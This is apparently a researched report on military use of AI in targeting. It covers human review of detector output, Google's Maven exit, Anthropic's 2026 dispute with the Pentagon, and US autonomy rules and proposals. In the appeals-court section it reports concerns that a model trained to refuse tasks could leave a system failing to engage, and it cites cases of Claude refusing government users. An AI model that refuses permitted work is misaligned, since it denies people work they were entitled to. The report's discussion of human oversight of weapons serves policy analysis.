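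An independent second source is probably the surest way to expose a false alarm, though these experiments did not test it. If a second reviewer with a different sensor also rejects 90% of the false alarms, about two of the 20 that the first reviewer approved get through, and about 4% of approvals are wrong. A second reviewer looking at the same picture may be fooled in the same way. If that person rejects only half of the 20, about 18% of approvals are wrong. A second review of the 65 approved vehicles would take just over three hours at three minutes each.

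Even a colleague who never saw the recommendation may not be fully independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 set of experiments, found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making the same kind of error after the AI was taken away. An analyst who has used the same detector for a year may likewise have learned its mistakes.

Limits on the rate of review would guarantee time for checking. Capping each reviewer at 20 vehicles an hour would allow three minutes per vehicle, and four reviewers could check all 244 in about three hours. None of these experiments isolated the effect of time. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit between seven and ten seconds, but also hid more of the aircraft in the harder rounds. A cap would also do little good if commanders still rewarded quick approvals. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks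 (2026), an institution's doctrine and staff evaluations determine whether staff treat judgement as an obligation or as friction.

Planted test cases would measure how well a unit checks the software's output. A supervisor could mix 20 known false alarms into a reviewer's queue, making sure that none could be sent to a weapon. A reviewer who normally rejects 90% of false alarms would be expected to catch about 18, and one who rejects half would be expected to catch about ten. The weaker reviewer would catch 14 or more only about one time in 17, so the supervisor could usually tell the two apart even with a small test. The test would also have to include real launchers, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. The supervisor could also insert footage in which the software had failed to mark a launcher, and see whether anyone noticed it.

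## Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, two suppliers that set limits

Commanders decide how carefully their staff check the software's output. The companies that make the software rarely see how military staff use it, but they can refuse to sell it or attach conditions to the sale. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, kept two conditions that the Pentagon wanted removed, and the government shut it out of defence work in response.

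### What Google supplied and why its staff objected

Google joined Maven in 2017 as a subcontractor, supplying machine-learning tools and engineering help for the software that labelled objects in drone video. Gizmodo made the work public in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. In internal emails obtained by Gizmodo and The Intercept, the figure was $15 million or more, with possible growth to $250 million a year. Either initial sum was tiny for Google, so it probably took the contract for the military work that might follow.

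Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 had signed when The New York Times published the letter in April, and the number later reached about 4,000. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019, so the company would still finish the work it had agreed to do.

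A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not build weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A Google representative told The Verge that under these principles the company would have stayed out of Maven because the project was too close to what they prohibited, even though the wording might have allowed it.

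### Whether labelling video is part of targeting

Google said in 2018 that its technology "flags images for human review" and was for non-offensive uses only. Greene had also assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and the Pentagon's public account of Maven was similar. The letter's signatories replied that these assurances excluded only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with the rest.

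Google's claim about human review fits everything known about Maven's first software, but its claim about non-offensive use is harder to defend, because finding an object is the first step of the targeting cycle. Maven's detections soon came with map positions, and in Barisha in October 2019 a commander called in an attack on a vehicle that Maven had detected. Google's contract had run out by then, and nobody has shown that any of its code was still in use. But the software marked the vehicle for a person to look at, which is the use Google had called non-offensive.

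The protesters therefore described the work more accurately than the company did, but that doesn't mean Google was right to leave. The same video can show that a man is not a fighter, and Robert Work, who had set up Maven, complained that the protesters considered the lives the software might take but not those it might save. Weather forecasts and maps also contribute to strikes, so a company that refused to sell anything that did could sell the military almost nothing.

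A narrower test is how closely the supplier fits its product to the search for targets. A weather forecaster does the same work for the military as for farmers and pilots. Maven's detector was trained on the kinds of object that the Pentagon most wanted to find, so anyone who helped build it was helping with that search. Google's tools were open source, as the company pointed out, so anyone could download them, and the Pentagon could keep using them after Google left. Google could withhold only its engineers' help and whatever they built specially for the project.

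More than a thousand academics signed a separate letter supporting the employees. The letter, drafted by Peter Asaro and others, warned that commanders would be tempted to weaken or drop human review once they regarded object recognition as reliable. Part of this warning has come true. Maven's detections now feed a platform that proposes targets and weapons, although people still approve the strikes.

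### Who did the work after Google left

Defenders of military work argue that when a careful company refuses, a less careful one takes its place. Palantir took over Google's part of Maven, and the project kept growing, so if the employees hoped to stop the Pentagon from using AI to find targets, they failed.

It is unclear whether the replacements were less careful, because no published comparison of error rates exists. The early detector was often wrong even while Google was one of the suppliers. The employees had also answered the argument in advance, writing that the project was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon were taking part. That is a reason for a person or company not to take part, but it does not protect anyone a drone might strike.

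In October 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a better case for staying when he argued that companies that withdraw lose their chance to influence how the armed forces use new technology. His argument works only if the customer will listen to a supplier that stays, and the Anthropic dispute tested whether it would.

Google gave up its pledge on 4 February 2025. In its revised principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer lists work it will not do. In an accompanying post, two senior executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first language model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general use by staff, and in 2026 Google agreed to provide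 its technology on classified networks.

That agreement probably permits a wide range of uses. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Some of Google's staff still want limits, and in March employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

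### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, an earlier order in the same lawsuit. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size.

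The military's version of Claude came with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The California district court noted that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger at the time. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the limits in place.

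The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for the next three months.

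Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model could overcome the reliability objection, but it would strengthen the surveillance objection because it could monitor people more effectively.

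Outsiders cannot check the testing behind Amodei's view of Claude's reliability. He had some commercial interest in looking principled, but a company is usually credible when it tells a customer worth up to $200 million to it that its product isn't good enough.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for suppliers with ties to foreign enemies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company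 to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formalized the designation under two separate laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

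The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. American forces kept using Anthropic's models in the war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their continued use might suggest the danger was not urgent. Or it might mean only that staff could not replace the software in the first days of a campaign, which would support the Pentagon's complaint about depending on a supplier it did not trust.

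Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. The California district court compared these reasons with the evidence.

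Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see what military users ask it or shut it down. The complaint about an operation came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

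There is more evidence for the claim about approving operations. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to their limits but said the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. If his account is right, the Pentagon had a fair objection. An officer with minutes to act cannot wait for a company's executives to discuss it, and the executives would be judging a particular operation, which Amodei said Anthropic did not want to do. The Pentagon could at least have planned around a flat prohibition.

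Michael himself did not act as if he were dealing with a saboteur. On 4 March, two days after signing the memo, he sent Amodei new contract wording and said they were "very close".

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because appeals under one of the laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It won the case in California and lost the one in Washington.

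In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not meet this definition, but accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

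The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person", not only an adversary, and applies to technology that someone may "manipulate" to affect how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and hidden code. Judge Gregory Katsas answered that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. RedState reports that he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

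The judges also seem to disagree about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic's limits existed only on paper and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage".

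Much of this difference is a matter of timing. Anthropic cannot alter a version of Claude that the Pentagon has already installed, but it could train the next version to refuse certain military tasks. If the Pentagon installed that version without noticing the change, a system might fail when someone needed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installation. The appeals court found the company's control over training to be enough.

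The danger is real but looks manageable. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and they can keep the old one if they dislike the result. Tests may not reveal a rare refusal, but that is true of every company's language model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than others in this respect. The appeals court cited cases in which Claude had refused government users. The California ruling describes one of them, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

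Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point less critically, saying that the government may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

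Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Defence contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon unless the court or the department changes the outcome.

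### What the limit on autonomous weapons allows

Neither of Anthropic's limits prevents the military from using Claude to recommend targets. The company objected to lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person approves the attack. If Claude reads intelligence reports and proposes a truck as a target, and an officer approves the strike, that use is within Anthropic's terms as the court described them. A spokesperson could therefore truthfully say that Anthropic refused to let its model run autonomous weapons, even while the military used the same model to prepare strikes.

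Michael has described the restrictions as much wider. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC in November that Anthropic barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management might well cover target recommendation. But RedState, whose account is unsympathetic to Anthropic's case and politics, lists weapons development among the uses the company permitted. Michael may have been describing older terms that Anthropic gave up during the negotiations.

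In July 2026 OpenAI published principles stating that its own Pentagon contracts have similar limits and allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the wording is as strict as it sounds, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it blacklisted Anthropic for demanding. But the wording may be looser. A clause that bans autonomous weapons only where law or policy already does so would add no restriction beyond "any lawful use". Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he is a competitor and wrote it hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his company.

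The table applies the different terms to the truck from the first section.

| | Label the truck in a video | Propose it for attack | Select and attack it without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge, 2018 to 2025 | Unclear | Probably barred | Barred |
| Anthropic's limits | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| OpenAI's limits, as it describes them | Allowed | Allowed if a person decides | Barred |
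| "Any lawful use" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |

Google's abandoned pledge was the strictest on recommending targets, since proposing a truck for attack comes close to directly facilitating injury. Anthropic and OpenAI set their limits later in the targeting cycle, at the final decision, so much of the protection depends on how well a person makes that decision, which the supplier cannot see. A unit whose officer approves every card without reading it would comply with Anthropic's terms, as would a unit whose staff catch most of the model's mistakes.

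Amodei's argument about reliability therefore applies to recommendations as well. A model that makes too many mistakes to attack by itself also makes too many to advise an officer who has only a few seconds to review each target. Anthropic could have asked for a minimum review time or a second source for each target. But such terms would have involved the company much more in how the military runs its operations, and the Pentagon had already refused much smaller demands.

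### Whether suppliers may set limits

The Pentagon's argument rests on elected authority. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces within laws that Congress passes, and nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses would have some power over national defence without answering to the public.

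Thayer (2026) also sets out the practical side of the objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to an operation while keeping control over what the customer may lawfully do with its product. Air defence is probably the hardest case for Anthropic, because the crews of gun systems that shoot down rockets have almost no time to decide, and insisting on a person's approval could cost lives. However, existing systems do this work with much simpler software than a language model, and Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare, which need not include shooting at rockets.

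Anthropic agrees that military decisions belong to the military. Amodei said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Companies routinely set conditions on what they sell, and a maker that knows how its product fails has good reason to warn customers against particular uses.

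A supplier's conditions amount to a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic could veto anything. The argument would be stronger if only one company could do the work, or if all the leading ones insisted on the same terms. Even then, the government could turn to the Defense Production Act. That would force a confrontation over the limits, but under a law Congress passed to let the government compel production when it needs to.

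The case for letting the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms is therefore strong, and Lin accepted it, but there is a much weaker case for also labelling the company a security risk. By cancelling the contract, the Pentagon would have ended any dependence on Claude in its own systems, and it could have told contractors not to build Claude into the systems they deliver. Hegseth's first order went much further and would have stopped, for example, a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

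The penalty may matter most to other suppliers. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on defence contracts could not survive the same treatment, and its managers would probably accept "any lawful use" without asking whether their software was fit for those uses. The Pentagon would then hear fewer warnings from the people who know the software best.

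OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. If Congress set the limits, every supplier would work under the same terms, chosen by elected representatives. Until then, what "any lawful use" permits depends on existing law and on the Pentagon's rules, which a defense secretary can change.

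## United States rules on human judgement in targeting

The Department of Defense's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not require a human in the loop. It covers only weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software that just recommends targets. In 2026 the Pentagon rewrote its targeting doctrine, the president ordered an update of the directive, and a Senate committee voted to turn parts of the directive into law.

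### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches the weapon and can override it, also fall under this definition. The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, had "human operator" instead of "operator". The change probably means little, because the current glossary defines an operator as a person.

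A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of tank. If an operator picks out five tanks crossing a bridge and leaves a missile to select among them, the missile is still semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the operator sets it to hit any tank of that model in the district.

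The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. Read literally, both definitions fit a drone that can search for targets but that its makers intend only for targets a pilot has marked. The directive partly resolves this overlap by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous for approval purposes, and by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon beyond what its approval covers. But a weapon's classification still depends a lot on what the armed service says it intends.

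### What the human judgement standard requires

Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source or human approval of each attack.

A commander could exercise judgement well before the weapon finds a target. If an armed drone were patrolling a road and attacked a truck, Pentagon officials could accept the commander's choice of area, time and target profile as an appropriate level of judgement, even though nobody saw the truck before the attack.

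The wording is flexible for a good reason. The crew of a gun that shoots down mortar rounds has seconds to act, while an officer considering a strike on an apartment block may have days. A rule strict enough for the apartment block would make the gun useless. However, the department could have set different minimums for different weapons. Without any minimum, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target and one who spends an hour can both claim to meet the standard.

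The rules also require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement, and lawyers must review each weapon.

### Testing

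The services must test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must test again after changes to the software, and watch for changes in the surroundings that call for further testing. Such changes affected Maven's detectors, whose accuracy fell in snow and in the Philippines. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data.

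The directive's section on testing mentions AI several times but gives no protocol or pass mark. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* correctly reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, but is wrong that it doesn't cover the use of AI. The directive aims to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" to "acceptable levels", so one service could accept one wrong attack in a hundred and another could accept one in a thousand.

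An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A drone that turns away from a marked truck and hits a bus fits this definition. The strike on the school in Minab fits it much less well, because commanders intended to hit that building but were wrong about what it was. On a narrow reading, a system that reliably hits the targets listed in an outdated database would cause no unintended engagements.

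### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

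The directive exempts four groups from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

These weapons must still meet the human judgement standard and pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the standard or the testing rules.

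Outsiders can't tell how much the review has constrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The department was still not commenting that October, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Perhaps no service had wanted to field a weapon that needed review, or perhaps the reviews were secret. A service could also have classified a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous. It has to document such a decision, but the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons advises on it only if asked.

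The 2023 revision made the procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and included a flowchart of the decisions officials must make. It also reported that experts saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called the revision the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

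### How the directive applies to a detector, a recommender and a self-guided drone

The table applies the directive to the kinds of system described in earlier sections, as if American forces used all of them.

| System | Category | Human judgement standard | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on an unarmed surveillance drone | Not covered | No | No |
| Detector on an armed drone whose pilot selects targets | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
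| Software that recommends targets to staff | Probably not covered | Probably not | No |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches a road for trucks to attack | Autonomous | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| Supervised gun that defends a base against rockets | Autonomous | Yes | No |

The directive excludes unarmed aircraft and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a detector that draws boxes on video from a surveillance drone, although it probably covers the same detector built into an armed drone. The boxes on the surveillance video may contribute just as much to a strike, since the analyst can pass the coordinates to another aircraft within minutes.

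Whether the directive covers a recommender such as Maven Smart System depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. The directive leaves that definition to the Pentagon's military dictionary. One could argue that Maven is part of a weapon system because it points out possible targets to operators, a function listed under semi-autonomous weapons, and because users can order a strike from the same screen. The more natural reading is that Maven is separate software that sends orders to weapons, so the directive does not cover it.

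Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon, it would be semi-autonomous as long as an officer selected the targets, so it would not need senior review. It would still have to go through the directive's testing, and its screens would have to meet the rules on clear controls. The department's ethical principles for AI already call for traceable methods and a way to switch off systems that act in unintended ways, but they are too general to determine how long an officer should spend on a target.

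The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets". The operator must choose the target but need not be able to call off the attack. A drone that can't be recalled because its signal is jammed is therefore in the same category as one the operator still controls through a fibre-optic cable. The testing rules would still apply, and testers should check how often the tracker drifts to another vehicle. The Russian drone that apparently picked out propane tanks by itself in Zaporizhzhia would have needed senior review if it had been American.

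The directive also excludes software for cyberattacks. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. He told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Recommendation software falls more naturally under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which describes how staff find, approve and attack targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and the 2018 edition is still the latest one publicly available. Bloomberg read the new version and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV.

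A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The size of this change would depend on which actions the software could take, and the passages Bloomberg quotes don't make that clear. If the software turned a satellite camera towards a road, or put a truck on a list of candidates, while a person watched, that would be a modest step from what Maven does now, and the directive would probably not apply. If the software launched a missile, it would be part of a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and any use outside the defensive exemptions would need senior review. Doctrine cannot override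 the directive, although the Pentagon can change the directive to match.

The document also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide any.

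The warning about over-reliance is apt, since people familiar with the Minab inquiry described that problem at Central Command. The warning would help a staff officer more if it came with a minimum review time or a list of checks. The doctrine also proposes that AI corroborate a target by comparing data from several platforms, which helps only if the platforms have observed the target independently.

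In response to Bloomberg, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the official did not define "critical", and air-defence systems that run on simple rules can select targets without counting as AI. The directive also does not require the practice the official described, so the department could abandon it without breaking its own rule.

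### The president's order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The secretary must then review the directive every year to keep up with what AI can do. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, told clients that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

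The memorandum does not mention human judgement. It asks for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Having a human on the loop could meet that test, and so perhaps could having an officer review the results afterwards and get the software corrected. But the memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to drop the existing standard. It criticises America's competitors for using AI with little regard for human oversight, and requires the update to respect the chain of command.

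The White House also wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use, a demand relevant to the Anthropic dispute. Only the government could then set limits on what the software may do.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. It may have issued a new one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may never become public.

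### Whether to replace the definitions or update them

The order set off an argument about what the directive should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, the think tank CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that an update would be enough, even though there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

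Under CSIS's approach, Maven Smart System would probably come under the directive's rules on testing and human judgement. This would match how the forces now fight, because a mistake in a target list, as in Minab, can do as much harm as one in a missile's guidance.

It is hard to decide how much of Maven should count as a weapon. Many of its users deal with supplies or budgets, and its software changes often. If every part of it counted as a weapon, the department would have to test and legally review tools that have nothing to do with targets, and officials might then do the reviews carelessly. A definition could cover only the functions that nominate or rank targets, but the language models that summarise intelligence would then be a borderline case.

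A smaller update could clarify what it means for an operator to *select* a target. At present, an officer who clicks "approve" on a computer's first choice after eight seconds has arguably selected it. The directive could require that the operator see the evidence behind a recommendation and have a realistic chance to reject it. This would be simpler than changing what counts as part of a weapon system, but it would help only with systems the directive already covers, unless the department extended it to systems that only recommend targets.

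### The proposals in Congress

Congress could put the rules into law, so that a defence secretary could not change them alone. On 10 June 2026, five days after the president's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 that included new provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text closely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

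The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would also write the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

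The records could be the most valuable part of the rule for anyone investigating a strike, because they would show whether software had proposed the target and on what grounds. Nobody outside the government can establish this for Minab. But the records would help only if the rule covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons. The reports of failures might also miss a case like Minab, because the software apparently worked as designed.

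Requiring a way to intervene is stricter than the directive's rule for semi-autonomous weapons. If the requirement applied to a jammed drone on its final approach or a missile that guides itself after launch, both would need an exception. Testing would also be a practical problem, because the draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational test office, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

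Several Democrats wanted to go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left the ban out. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced separate bills on autonomous weapons and military AI, and the committee's text includes substantial parts of Kelly's. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the final bill.

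By 17 November none of this was law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed the same month, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Reed's provisions would probably return in that case, because Democrats won both chambers in November and he is in line to chair the Senate committee.

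### A command for autonomous warfare

While these rules are unsettled, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with powers like those of an armed service (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). In October, Hegseth said each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

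The command does not exist yet. Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to prepare for it, National Law Review reports. The president can create a combatant command by himself, but he must notify Congress, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command, with its own budget and authority to conduct operational tests. The Army has meanwhile ordered its staff to speed up work on several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", so that units have them by the 2028 budget year.

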